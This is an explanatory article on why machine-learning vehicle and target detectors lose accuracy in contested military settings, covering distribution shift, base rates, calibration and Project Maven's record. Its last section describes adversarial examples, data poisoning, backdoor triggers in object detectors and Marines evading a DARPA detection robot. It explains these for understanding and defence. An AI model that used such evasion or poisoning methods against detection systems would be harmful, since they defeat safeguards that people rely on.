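# The reliability of machine learning in permissive and non-permissive operating environments

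## What permissive and non-permissive environments are, and what reliability means in each

A vehicle detector is a program that marks where it finds vehicles in a camera image. Driverless taxis and some military drones use them. On a city street that the taxi company has mapped, most vehicles are in plain view with their lights working, because their drivers want to be seen. If the detector misses a parked van, a radar may still register it, the car can brake, and engineers can study the recording later. When a drone carries the same detector over a front line, crews hide their vehicles under nets and trees, wrecks lie among the working trucks, smoke obscures the view, and jamming may cut the radio link to the person who could have checked the result. Even though the software is the same, its accuracy on the street is weak evidence of how accurate it will be on the drone.

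In a permissive environment, such as a mapped street, those in control allow or help the operation, and the operator can rely on supporting services like power, maps, satellite navigation, data links and repair. An environment is non-permissive if someone works against the system or the operator cannot rely on those services, as on the front line. Many writers call non-permissive environments "contested".

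### What the military definition covers

In US military doctrine, "permissive" has a narrower meaning. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) calls an environment permissive when the host nation's military and police control it and have the "intent and capability to assist operations that a unit intends to conduct". In an uncertain environment, the host government's forces lack "totally effective control of the territory and population", whether they oppose the operation or welcome it. In a hostile environment, they do not have control. These definitions come from the November 2021 edition and may differ from current doctrine, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* lists a December 2025 edition.

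All three definitions depend on who controls the territory. This helps a commander decide whether a unit can drive to an embassy or must fight its way there, but it is less useful to an engineer. Read literally, the definitions do not cover a government that fully controls its territory and opposes the operation, which is roughly the situation a drone faces in a well-policed enemy state. They also leave out signals. A friendly government may firmly control a city while a jammer across the border blocks satellite navigation in half its streets. The city would be classed as permissive under the doctrine, but a machine that needs satellite navigation would still fail there.

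The Department of Defense dictionary also uses "hostile" in a broader sense. Its entry for "vulnerability" describes a system that loses its ability to function under "a certain level of effects in an unnatural (man-made) hostile environment". Here "hostile" describes what reaches the equipment, regardless of who governs the area. Engineers who write about military autonomy have broadened the term further. *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things* (Kott, 2018), a US Army Research Laboratory paper, describes an enemy who fires on machines, jams the channels between them, feeds them misleading information and plants malicious software on them. The environment then includes radio signals, computing infrastructure and the data a machine receives, as well as territory. This wider sense is the useful one for machine learning because a model's output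 depends on its inputs, which an opponent can reach without holding any ground.

### How a model learns, and what a test score covers

A machine-learning model is, in effect, a formula with a large number of adjustable values. To train a vehicle detector, developers collect images, and people mark the vehicles in each one. These marks are called labels. A training program runs the model on an image, compares its output with the labels, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Nobody writes a rule for what a truck looks like, so the model relies on whatever regularities separated trucks from background in the training images, some of which may be accidents of the collection. If every truck in the images stood on asphalt, the model may detect trucks partly by the asphalt.

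A good score on the training images proves little, since a model with enough adjustable values can come close to memorising them. Developers therefore hold back some labelled images, the test set, and use them only for counting right and wrong answers. If the detector gets 960 of 1,000 test images right, its score is 96%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way. The margin is an estimate of how far the score would probably move if the developers drew another thousand images from the same source. It does not cover images from a different source, however large the test set.

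*Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (Kott and Stump, 2019) contrasts two sources of data. Its example of favourable data is ImageNet, the public image collection used to develop much of modern image recognition: the images are plentiful and labelled, and each has one main class. Images from the field contain partly hidden objects and ambiguous detections, and few if any have useful labels. The chapter is conceptual and reports no measurements. Its assessment of what AI could do reflects the state of the field in 2019, but its point about data has aged better, because a more capable model does not by itself provide recent, labelled images of the front line.

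Developers often fill the gap with simulation. According to an undated article from DSIAC, a US defence information centre, engineers usually build a computer model of the vehicle or aircraft, run it through simulated surroundings that are as realistic as they can make them, then transfer what it has learned to the physical machine and test that. The article warns that a system trained this way is brittle when it encounters something the simulation left out, a weakness engineers call the simulation-to-real gap. A simulator score measures performance only in the simulated weather and lighting and against the simulated opponents.

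### Reliability and the operating envelope

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its task correctly under stated conditions for a stated time or number of uses. Each part of this definition affects the probability. The task description has to specify which errors count, because a detector can report a vehicle that is not there (a false alarm) or fail to report one that is (a miss), and reducing one kind of error often increases the other. Reliability also falls as the number of uses grows. If a detector is right on 99% of images and its errors are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of processing 100 images without an error.

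Errors often cluster. A bank of fog can spoil every image for ten minutes and none for the rest of the day. At the same average error rate, clustered errors produce more faultless runs than independent errors do, but also some runs that are wrong throughout. Two detectors with the same 99% average can therefore differ greatly in reliability, and the average does not show the difference.

The stated conditions make up the operating envelope, the conditions in which the developers designed the system to work and tested it. For road vehicles the usual term is "operational design domain". An envelope for a driverless taxi might name certain districts, a top speed, and the kinds of weather in which the car may drive. Evidence supports a reliability figure only inside the envelope. The system sometimes works outside it too, but nobody has a figure for how reliably. Commercial operators can often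 confine their machines to the envelope. DSIAC gives the example of geofencing, a software boundary that keeps a vehicle or warehouse robot within a controlled area, and contrasts this with military systems, which face far more unknown variables.

An envelope can include hostile conditions. A developer may state that a drone holds its course under jamming up to a certain strength, then test that claim on a range where engineers can increase the jamming step by step. This works for conditions that engineers can measure and reproduce, but much less well for an opponent's ingenuity, which they cannot increase in measured steps. Operators also differ in how much control they have over whether the system stays inside its envelope. A taxi company can suspend service when it snows, but a unit under attack has to use the equipment it has in whatever weather it gets, and the opponent has a strong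 incentive to attack when conditions are worst for the detector.

### What a permissive setting supplies

Much of what makes a civilian system reliable comes from outside the software and is easy to overlook. For example, the public cooperates without being asked. Most road users keep to their lanes, obey the signals and want to avoid hitting a driverless car, so a model that predicts their movements from past recordings will usually be about right. Kott observes that military machines will often deal with people under extreme physical and mental stress, who may not behave as they would in benign conditions. This applies to friendly troops and civilians as well as the enemy.

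Infrastructure is stable too, so power, mobile networks and distant data centres are available when a system needs them. Kott writes that most successful AI relied on very large supplies of computing and electricity, with remote computers to fall back on, while a battlefield system has to run on small sensors, miniature robots and soldiers' handheld radios. He argues that sending the heavy computation elsewhere by radio won't solve this problem, because the enemy will interfere with the network.

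Permissive and non-permissive environments also differ in how easily a system can recover from an error. A driverless car that cannot interpret a scene can often slow down and pull over, and someone can come and fetch it, so designers rely heavily on stopping when the system is in doubt. Under fire, stopping may be the most dangerous thing a vehicle can do. Kott and Stump describe a similar dilemma in software that defends military computers against malicious programs. Neither acting nor doing nothing is a safe default for this software, because it may delete something vital and disable a friendly machine, and a commander has to weigh that risk against the death or destruction that may follow if it does nothing.

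Permissive settings also provide known outcomes. The taxi company can find out whether the shape in the road was a van or a shadow, and the corrected answer becomes a new training example. Nobody can walk across a front line to check. The outcomes that are observed may also mislead. Kott and Stump point out that an action can succeed even though it was the wrong one, and an algorithm that learns from that success learns the wrong lesson. Armed forces also deliberately withhold some evidence. The Department of Defense dictionary defines "wartime reserve modes" as characteristics and procedures of sensors, communications and weapons that help most if opposing commanders do not know them beforehand. A model trained on peacetime recordings of an opponent's equipment therefore has no examples of these modes.

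Finally, a civilian developer can postpone a launch if tests go badly, and the streets will be much the same a few months later. According to DSIAC, training in detailed simulations for Defense Department platforms can take months or even years. The two Army researchers expect both friendly and enemy forces to change tactics continuously, so a system that takes this long to train can be out of date when it arrives.

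### Three departures from permissive conditions

A setting can stop being permissive in three ways, each of which damages reliability differently and needs a different remedy.

The surroundings may simply be unfamiliar. DSIAC gives the example of a drone that moves from a dense city to a coast, where its sensors take in a very different scene. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use, and it can lower accuracy sharply without anyone intending it. Much of what makes a battlefield hard is distribution shift of this kind, including rubble from fallen buildings and smoke from a burning depot. Developers can add photographs of rubble to the training set, and the rubble will not change in response.

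Kott writes, and repeats in a later chapter with Stump, that machines on a battlefield have to operate in an "intentionally hostile and not merely randomly dangerous world". This distinction changes what a reliability figure means. In a randomly dangerous world, reliability is a frequency. With enough observations, for example, an engineer can estimate how often ice on the roads will cause trouble. In an intentionally hostile world, the frequency depends on somebody's choices. Suppose a detector misses only vehicles that stand under trees, and these make up 1% of the vehicles in its test set. Its miss rate is 1%. A crew that notices the weakness will park under trees whenever it can, and the miss rate for that crew's vehicles will approach 100%, even though the software hasn't changed and the original measurement was sound. An adversary who watches how a system behaves and changes tactics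 to make it fail is called an adaptive opponent, and a test score taken before the opponent adapts can't include the effect of the adaptation.

The distinction between permissive and non-permissive environments is less clear in practice than the terms suggest. Crews park trucks under trees for shade as well as to hide them, and an engineer who looks at a missed truck may be unable to tell why it was parked there. The reason matters because new training images may permanently fix a weakness that showed up by accident, but if an opponent is exploiting the weakness, the new images may work only until the opponent finds another.

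Supporting services can also fail while the scene in front of the camera still looks as it did in training. The cause can be jamming, a storm, or the operator's own decision. Kott notes that a force may keep radio silence to avoid detection, and its machines then lose contact too. In these cases, the model may be as accurate as ever while the system around it fails. Suppose a detector marks 96% of vehicles, and the data link delivers half of its reports to a person. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, the person hears of 48% of the vehicles. Better training could raise that to 50% at most, so further improvement requires a better link or a design that can work without one.

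The departures usually occur together at a front line, which is one reason a single word like "contested" can obscure which of them caused a given failure.

### Permissive by degrees

The military definitions include an intermediate category, "uncertain", between control and its absence. For a machine-learning system, the gradations are finer and conditions change faster. Suppose, for example, that a camera counts the trucks passing through the gate of a fenced supply depot well behind the fighting. The drivers are friendly, the depot has its own generator, and a clerk's log shows each evening whether the count was right. Although the country outside may be hostile in the doctrinal sense, the camera operates under nearly all the favorable conditions it would have on a city street, at least until the depot comes under attack.

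A city street can become less permissive for driverless cars without a war. A power cut may darken the traffic lights and take down part of the phone network, or a crowd may block driverless taxis. The police may still be in control and willing to help, so the street is as permissive as before by the military definition. But the cars have lost some of the cooperation and infrastructure that their reliability figures depend on.

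Whether an environment is permissive also depends on the system, so the same place can be permissive for one system and non-permissive for another at the same time. Jamming satellite navigation can strand one drone but may not affect another that navigates by comparing the ground below with stored images, and it does not affect a camera bolted to a gate.

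## Why measured accuracy does not carry over to different conditions

A test score is an average over the images in the test set. For example, a vehicle detector that is right on 98% of clear images and 70% of smoky ones would score 95.2% on a test set of 900 clear images and 100 smoky ones. Over a town where six images in ten contain smoke, the same detector would be right about 81% of the time, solely because the mix of images is different.

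Developers often assume that the training images, the test images and the images a system receives in use are all independent draws from a single source. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the "closed-world assumption". Three main kinds of distribution shift break this assumption.

### Three kinds of shift

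Statisticians write *x* for an input, here an image, and *y* for its correct label, such as "military" or "civilian". In the test data, p(x) is how often each kind of image occurs, p(y) is how often each label occurs, and p(y|x) is how likely each label is to be correct for a given image. Below, q(x), q(y) and q(y|x) are the same quantities in the field.

In covariate shift, the images change but the correct label for any given image does not, so q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y|x) equals p(y|x). For example, a truck under snow should still be labeled a truck. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. They also list causes inside the machine, such as a camera that blurs or a sensor mounting that degrades and vibrates. A vehicle under shellfire could suffer both problems even in the place where engineers tested it.

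Accuracy can fall in new conditions even when the correct answers stay the same, because a model only approximates the relation between images and labels. Training corrects that approximation only for images like those in the training set. A detector that finds trucks partly by the asphalt beneath them may do very well on roads but badly in a ploughed field.

In label shift, the proportions of the labels change but each kind of object looks the same as before, so q(y) differs from p(y) while q(x|y) equals p(x|y). Suppose 30% of the vehicles in the test set are military, but the drone then flies over a road full of refugees' cars, where only 1% are. The army trucks and the cars look the same as they did in the test set, but most of the detector's alarms may now be wrong, as the arithmetic below shows.

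Concept shift means that the correct label for the same image changes, so q(y|x) differs from p(y|x). For example, a militia might drive white pickups of one model, which developers label "hostile". If the militia abandons the pickups when it loses the town, and relief workers start driving them, an identical photograph now needs the opposite label. Somebody has to find out what has changed and relabel the images, because neither a better camera nor a more accurate model of the old data will help.

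*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications* (Novak, 2021), a Software Engineering Institute paper on defence purchasing, lists all three kinds of shift. It calls label shift "prior probability shift" and concept shift "concept drift". Novak expects most deployed systems to encounter shift several times during their working lives and advises buyers to plan for regular retraining.

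A system can also encounter unfamiliar data within its operating envelope. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A rare European sign is inside the detector's envelope, unlike a Chinese sign, but the training set may contain too few examples for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because the developers chose training settings that gave the best overall score but made the model worse at recognizing that sign. A specification that lists snow as an operating condition therefore shows only that the developers intended the system to work in snow, and test results in snow are needed to show whether the model learned to do so.

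The ordinary test score also does not show how a particular model will respond to a shift, so two detectors with the same score may react quite differently to the same smoke. Novak describes an experiment in which Google researchers used one training process to produce fifty versions of an image-recognition model. All fifty did well on the standard test, but their results on stress tests varied widely, and some versions that coped with pixelated images did poorly on high-contrast ones. The versions differed in small, arbitrary ways that the standard test could not detect.

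### Reweighting a test score

If engineers know how the mix of images has changed, they can sometimes estimate field accuracy from the old test results. The method is to give each test image a weight of q(x)/p(x), which is how common that kind of image is in the field divided by how common it is in the test set. The weighted average of the errors then estimates the field error:

field error = average over test images of [q(x)/p(x)] × error on x

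In the smoke example, clear images make up 90% of the test set and 40% of field images, so each gets a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Smoky images go from 10% to 60%, so each gets a weight of 6. The weighted accuracy is 81.2%, the same figure as before, and the engineers got it without labeling any field images.

The reweighted estimate is less certain than the original score because it depends mostly on the 100 smoky images, each of which now counts as much as 13 or 14 clear ones. Its margin of error is more than 5 percentage points either way, compared with about 1.3 for the original score. The more the field differs from the test set, the fewer images determine most of the estimate.

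Reweighting fails altogether where the field contains inputs that the test set lacked. If the test set had no snow, p(x) is zero for snowy images, so the weight requires a division by zero and there are no snowy results to count more heavily. Suppose a fifth of the field images contain snow and the detector is right on 81.2% of the rest. Until it is tested on snowy images, its overall accuracy can be narrowed only to a range from about 65%, if it fails on every snowy image, to about 85%, if it gets them all right.

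Every photograph is unique, so engineers cannot look up p(x) for an image. They have to sort images into groups, such as "smoke" and "clear", or train a second model to estimate the ratio. A single group can include images that differ in important ways, such as thin white smoke and the black smoke of an oil fire. To estimate q(x), engineers also need a representative sample of field images, which is hard to collect if drones fly mainly in good weather. The method also assumes that correct labels have not changed, so it cannot detect the problem with the white pickups.

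### What the Ben-David bound guarantees

Another approach is to ask how bad the field error could be. The computer scientist Shai Ben-David and his colleagues proved a well-known limit, which they published in 2010. For a model that chooses between two labels:

field error ≤ test error + ½d + λ

The divergence, d, measures how much the rate of disagreement between two models can differ between test images and field images. The two models must belong to the same family, for instance neural networks with the same design but different adjustable values. Each pair disagrees on some fraction of the test images and some fraction of the field images, and d is twice the largest gap between those fractions for any pair in the family. The term λ, the best achievable joint error, is the lowest sum of test error and field error that any single model in the family can reach.

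The proof compares the detector with a reference model, the model with the lowest joint error. The detector's field error is at most its disagreement rate with the reference model in the field plus the reference model's own field error. By the definition of d, the two models' disagreement rate in the field exceeds their disagreement rate on the test images by at most ½d. Their disagreement rate on the test images is at most the sum of their test errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

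If the test error is 4%, half the divergence is 30 percentage points and λ is 5%, the field error is at most 39%. It could be much lower, perhaps 6%. If some pair of models agrees on every test image and disagrees on every field image, half the divergence is 100 points, so the bound exceeds 100% and places no limit on the error. Large neural networks are flexible enough that this is a real risk when field images look very different from test images.

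Engineers can roughly estimate the divergence from unlabelled field images by checking how easily a program can tell them apart from test images. They can't calculate λ without field labels, which they usually lack. But λ can be large even when the divergence is close to zero. With the white pickups, the images may be the same as before, but a model that labels them correctly in the old data labels them wrongly in the new. A team that measured only the divergence would miss this problem.

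The bound also limits only the average error over all field images, so the error on one type of vehicle can be much higher. It assumes fixed field conditions. If an opponent changes tactics, q changes and engineers have to estimate the terms again.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Label shift can make a detector's alarms untrustworthy even if it performs on each type of vehicle exactly as it did in testing. Suppose a detector finds 90% of military vehicles and raises a false alarm on 5% of civilian ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 vehicles at two base rates.

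| Base rate | Military vehicles | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Share of all vehicles labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 270 | 35 | 88.5% | 93.5% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15.4% | 95.0% |

When 30% of vehicles are military, an operator who acts on an alarm will usually be right. When only 1% are, about five alarms in six are false. The number of false alarms rises only slightly, but correct alarms become rare because there are so few military vehicles. Overall accuracy goes up, because the detector classifies civilian vehicles a little more accurately than military ones and nearly all the vehicles are now civilian. A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the detector had improved.

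For 88.5% of the detector's alarms to be correct at the 1% base rate, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.12%. They could do this by requiring stronger evidence for an alarm, but the detector would then miss more military vehicles.

False alarms can outnumber real finds in satellite images because the objects sought take up so little of the picture. Vice Admiral Whitworth, as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, told The Cipher Brief that the objects it seeks fill about 0.02 percent of the field of view, and that other countries are hiding them. That figure is a share of area, not a base rate, but it gives a sense of scale. A detector that checked such a picture in patches the size of the object would examine about 5,000 patches to find one. If it raised a false alarm on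 only one patch in a thousand, it would still raise about five per picture.

A high base rate can also work in the operator's favour. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson recounts an argument she heard that a rather poor detector might be good enough in a Pacific war if commercial ships and small civilian boats have had time to leave a section of sea, because nearly everything still there would belong to the enemy. If 95% of the remaining vessels were the enemy's, the detector in the table would be right in 99.7% of its alarms. But the 95% is an assumption about who has left, and the detector cannot check it. Manson adds that a force would also have to be very careful about its own vessels.

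Label shift is the easiest of the three kinds to correct if somebody knows the new base rate, because the 90% and 5% still hold and the correction takes only arithmetic. On a battlefield, the base rate may differ from one road to the next and change overnight. The two percentages may not hold either, since moving the system to a place with a different proportion of military vehicles usually changes the background and the weather too.

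### Why confidence stays high when accuracy falls

Many detectors attach a confidence figure to each answer. If a detector is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Because of how the software calculates confidence, the figure often doesn't drop in unfamiliar conditions, so an operator can't rely on a drop as a warning.

A typical model scores each category by adding up evidence for it, such as light and dark patterns in the image. A standard formula then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The calculation doesn't measure whether the image resembles the training data, so a model whose only categories are "launcher" and "truck" will divide 100 percent between them even when the picture shows a haystack.

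Unfamiliar conditions can even raise a model's confidence. With two categories, if one scores 2.2 points higher than the other, the model's confidence is 90%. If glare from snow strengthens a pattern beyond anything in the training images and doubles the lead to 4.4 points, the confidence rises to nearly 99%, even though the glare adds no evidence about the vehicle.

Label shift makes a detector's confidence differ from its accuracy even when the images are not unusual. In the refugee example, 88.5% of the detector's alarms were right in the test, so if it were well calibrated, its average confidence in those alarms would be about 88.5%. The vehicles on the refugee road look the same, so its average confidence would stay at about 88.5%, although only 15.4% of its alarms there are right.

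Developers can adjust a model's confidence figures to match its results on held-out data, but the adjustment is valid only for similar data. *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, a paper on network intrusion detection, notes that calibration is known to degrade when the data in use differ from the training data, and that researchers in that field seldom check reported probabilities for each class or under such a shift. Good accuracy is no substitute for such a check. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 500 models on five properties, including ordinary accuracy, accuracy under shift and calibration, and found the properties largely independent, with a few exceptions that seemed specific to particular datasets.

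A US Air Force trial is a well-known military example of a program overestimating its accuracy under new conditions. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described it in 2021, and *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports his remarks. An experimental target-recognition program had done well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for multiple missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was "accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its own accuracy at 90%. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

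The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the viewing angle, though people often tell this story as one about the angle. Any of the three could have caused much of the drop, and a trial that changed one at a time would have shown which. Simpson's remarks are also one official's spoken account, not a test report. He did not say how many images the Air Force used or what counted as a correct answer. The 90% might be the program's average confidence, or the share of cases in which its confidence was high. The trial is good evidence that a large gap between confidence and accuracy can occur in a military system, but not of how large the gap usually is.

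### Maven away from the desert

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video, has a longer public record. Its detections now appear in the Maven Smart System, a map-based Palantir program that combines many sources of intelligence. The military has published few accuracy figures. Most come from journalists, especially Manson, who wrote a book about the project.

The early results were poor even on the footage the project was meant for. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that special operators in Somalia found the first algorithms useless and disconnected them. When they tried again with a contractor's help, more than half of the detections were still wrong. But during one raid, an algorithm detected a person in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Average accuracy can hide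 this benefit, since people and software may miss different things.

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, says that in later tests Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training data contained mostly deserts, and its success rate dropped elsewhere.

In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Manson said algorithms that had become good enough in desert conditions fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, they failed to recognise tanks or to find objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

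In Ukraine, the algorithms also could not identify tanks with their turrets blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage. Two kinds of shift can cause errors in damage assessment. If the turret is lying beside the hull, images like this were missing from the training data, and adding examples of wrecks will help. If a tank has burned out inside but still looks intact, the correct label has changed even though the image looks the same. More training on similar photographs won't solve that, so the operator needs another source of information, such as a heat sensor.

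The interview does not specify whether "accuracy" counts misses, false alarms or both, so a detector that scores 30% might miss most tanks or report tanks where there are none. The accounts also give no human score for the same images. Snow hides vehicles from people too, so without that score it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the training data and how much from a harder task. Manson said that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms at first because it had no human baseline.

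Retraining helped in Ukraine, where scores began to recover after the team collected satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. Manson spoke of retraining "overnight" in the conversation with Bateman, but she told The Wire China that the recovery took time. Both can be true, because a training run may finish in a night once people have gathered and labelled the images. Labelling was a persistent problem for Maven. Military volunteers were inconsistent, and some became so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. According to Kraus, the 18th Airborne Corps was not frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine until May 2022, about three months after the invasion.

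The US military has tried to collect data in advance for a possible conflict with China. In 2023 it began a large effort to gather images of Chinese ships, and an algorithm later recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Even so, Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be". In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), she explains that spray on the lens of a small drone boat could make an algorithm lose track of a ship. The training data may contain thousands of pictures of that ship but very few taken through a wet lens.

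More recent accounts say more about Maven's speed than its accuracy. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. It says that performance has improved dramatically since 2024 and that human analysts still review the labels, but it gives no detection accuracy for any type of terrain. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims that Maven can tell objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". The number of strikes and this general claim don't show how the detector now performs in snow or jungle, so they give no basis for assuming that the old 10% to 30% still applies or that the gap has closed.

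### How quickly data goes out of date

Conditions can also change while a system stays in one place. Computer security is a good field for studying this because researchers have large collections of date-stamped network traffic and malware. Armies rarely have comparable collections of front-line images.

Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) studied two tasks, detecting network intrusions and identifying malware, in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a report by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force. They found that the datasets for both tasks suffer from distribution shift and that the age of the data matters as well as its quality. If only recent data are useful, developers have less data to train on, which limits how accurate the model can be in the first place.

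Steier and colleagues recommend splitting a dataset into segments to estimate how fast its value decays. A developer might train a model on the oldest segment and test it on each later one. Suppose the model's accuracy is 96% on data from the same quarter and falls by three percentage points each quarter after that. If the operator needs at least 87%, the model has a shelf life of about three quarters before it needs complete retraining. This estimate assumes that conditions will keep changing at the same pace, and a new type of attack or a new offensive could make it wrong within a day.

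They also recommend standard statistical checks such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares how the values of one measurement, such as file size, are spread in the old and new data. The test can confirm that inputs have changed, but it can't detect concept shift if the inputs look the same. A change in the inputs also doesn't always reduce accuracy.

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of malware detection on Android phones, found that as the gap between the dates of the training and test data grew, accuracy fell on both unaltered inputs and inputs altered to fool the detector. Retraining with newer data added to the training set reduced the loss of robustness but did not eliminate it.

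Retraining for one condition can also weaken a model in another. Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added malware with disguised code to a detector's training set. The detector then did better on similar samples but worse on a large, more varied collection. If image detectors behave the same way, a team that retrains one for snow should test it again in the desert before using it there.

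### Whether larger pretrained models narrow the gap

Developers of image models now usually start with a large model already trained on millions or even billions of general pictures (pretraining), then train it further on their own, smaller collection (fine-tuning). One might expect a model pretrained on pictures of trucks in every kind of weather to work better on a snowy front line than one trained only on desert footage.

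Corso and colleagues found that extra training data, combining several models and fine-tuning from large pretrained models all raised their overall reliability score. They also cite earlier work in which averaging a pretrained model's weights from before and after fine-tuning greatly improved accuracy under changed conditions while keeping accuracy high on the original task. This suggests that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can erase some of the breadth a model gained in pretraining, and that developers can recover part of it.

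The overall score is the average of five scores, so a rise in it does not show that accuracy under shift rose by the same amount. The work dates from 2023 and covers three tasks, none of them on a battlefield. Vision models have grown considerably since then, so the benefit may be larger now, but these results can't show by how much. Corso and colleagues also cite research showing that the content of the pretraining data strongly affects robustness, so size alone does not ensure it.

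Public pictures cover some conditions far better than others, which matters for military use. Many show snow, smoke and odd camera angles, which should help with many kinds of covariate shift, but far fewer show a particular army's missile launchers, especially from overhead and under netting. A detector also cannot learn from any collection of pictures, however large, that only 1% of the vehicles on today's road are military, or that relief workers drove off in the militia's pickups this morning.

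## How an opponent changes the inputs on purpose

If a detector misses vehicles under trees, crews who know this can park there and turn a rare error into a common one. The average error over likely inputs is a useful measure when nobody is trying to fool the model. Against an opponent, the useful measure is the worst error over the inputs he can realistically produce.

### Average error and worst-case error

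Let error(x) be the chance that a model is wrong on input x, and let p(x), as before, be how often that input occurs in the test data. Then:

average error = sum over all x of p(x) × error(x)

An opponent can treat each input x as a starting point and change it. Write A(x) for the set of inputs he can afford to turn x into, including x itself. Then:

worst-case error = average over x of [the largest error(x′) for any x′ in A(x)]

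If x is a truck on an open road, A(x) might contain the same truck behind a smokescreen, but not the truck in a tunnel if the nearest tunnel is a day's drive away. The second formula still averages over starting points, because the opponent has to start from the trucks and roads he has. But it does not weight x′ by how common it is. An input that never occurred in testing counts in full if the opponent can produce it and the model gets it wrong.

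Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time in common conditions and 10% of the time in a rare one, which makes up 1% of the test set. Its accuracy on the test set is 98.1%. If the opponent puts half his vehicles in the rare condition, the classifier's accuracy on his vehicles is 54.5%, and if he puts all of them there, it is 10%. The table shows how two improvements would change these figures.

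| Classifier | Test score | Half the vehicles moved | All the vehicles moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.1% | 54.5% | 10% |
| Common conditions improved from 99% to 99.9% | 99.0% | 55.0% | 10% |
| Rare condition improved from 10% to 60% | 98.6% | 79.5% | 60% |

A team that wants a higher test score would choose the first improvement, which does almost nothing against the opponent.

The 10% is also uncertain, because a test set of 1,000 images would contain only ten from the rare condition. One right answer in ten is consistent with a true accuracy from under 1% to about 45%, so the classifier's accuracy after the opponent moves half his vehicles could be anywhere from about 50% to 72%.

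The worst-case formula assumes that the opponent knows which of his options is worst for the model. In practice he may have to guess or experiment, so much of the debate about real attacks is about how much he needs to know.

### What interference does to a detector

Concealment, such as a net over a truck, removes evidence, so the detector misses more targets, as human observers do. Decoys cause false alarms by adding evidence of something that isn't there.

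An opponent can also leave an object in plain view but add a pattern designed to make the model give a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A person may not notice the change, or may see a garish sticker and still recognise the object. MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019) describes a replica turtle, made by four researchers at MIT, that an image-recognition program labelled a rifle from many angles.

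Data poisoning changes the model instead of the scene. If an opponent gets altered or wrongly labelled examples into the training set, the model learns something its developers did not intend. This may lower accuracy overall, which testing would probably reveal. It may also create a backdoor, where the model works normally until a particular cue appears and then fails. An ordinary test set does not contain the cue, so the test score looks normal.

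*CIS-BA* (2025) tested backdoored object detectors on video. The cue that triggered the backdoor was how objects in the scene interacted, rather than a visible mark. In four videos with varied light, angles and distances, the cue made the detectors fail nearly 100% of the time. In two videos with more extreme angles and longer distances, the rate was only 5% lower. These results are evidence of what a backdoor can do once it is in a model, but not of how hard it would be for an enemy to put one into a military model.

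An opponent may be able to alter training data without breaking into a database. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation for the US defence research agency DARPA (Bastian, 2025), lists eight points at which someone could interfere with a battlefield system, including the environment where developers collect training data. A force that retrains its detector on recent images of the front, as the Maven team did in Ukraine, is using scenes that the enemy partly arranged.

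### The Marines and the cardboard box

An opponent doesn't need to know anything about a model's internals to find inputs it gets wrong. Paul Scharre describes a DARPA trial that tested this in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* gives the details. DARPA was developing a robotic system to warn an infantry squad of people approaching through a city. A squad of Marines walked around in front of it for six days to supply training data. On the seventh day, any Marine who could touch the robot without being detected would win.

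The system detected none of the eight Marines who tried to evade it. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Another two hid under a cardboard box, and Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre the story, said people could hear them giggling the whole time. One stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

A moving cardboard box would have been very rare in six days of recordings of walking Marines, so it would have had almost no effect on an average error. But the Marines could easily use one. If they were the same Marines who had supplied the data, as the account suggests, they also had a good idea of what was missing from it.

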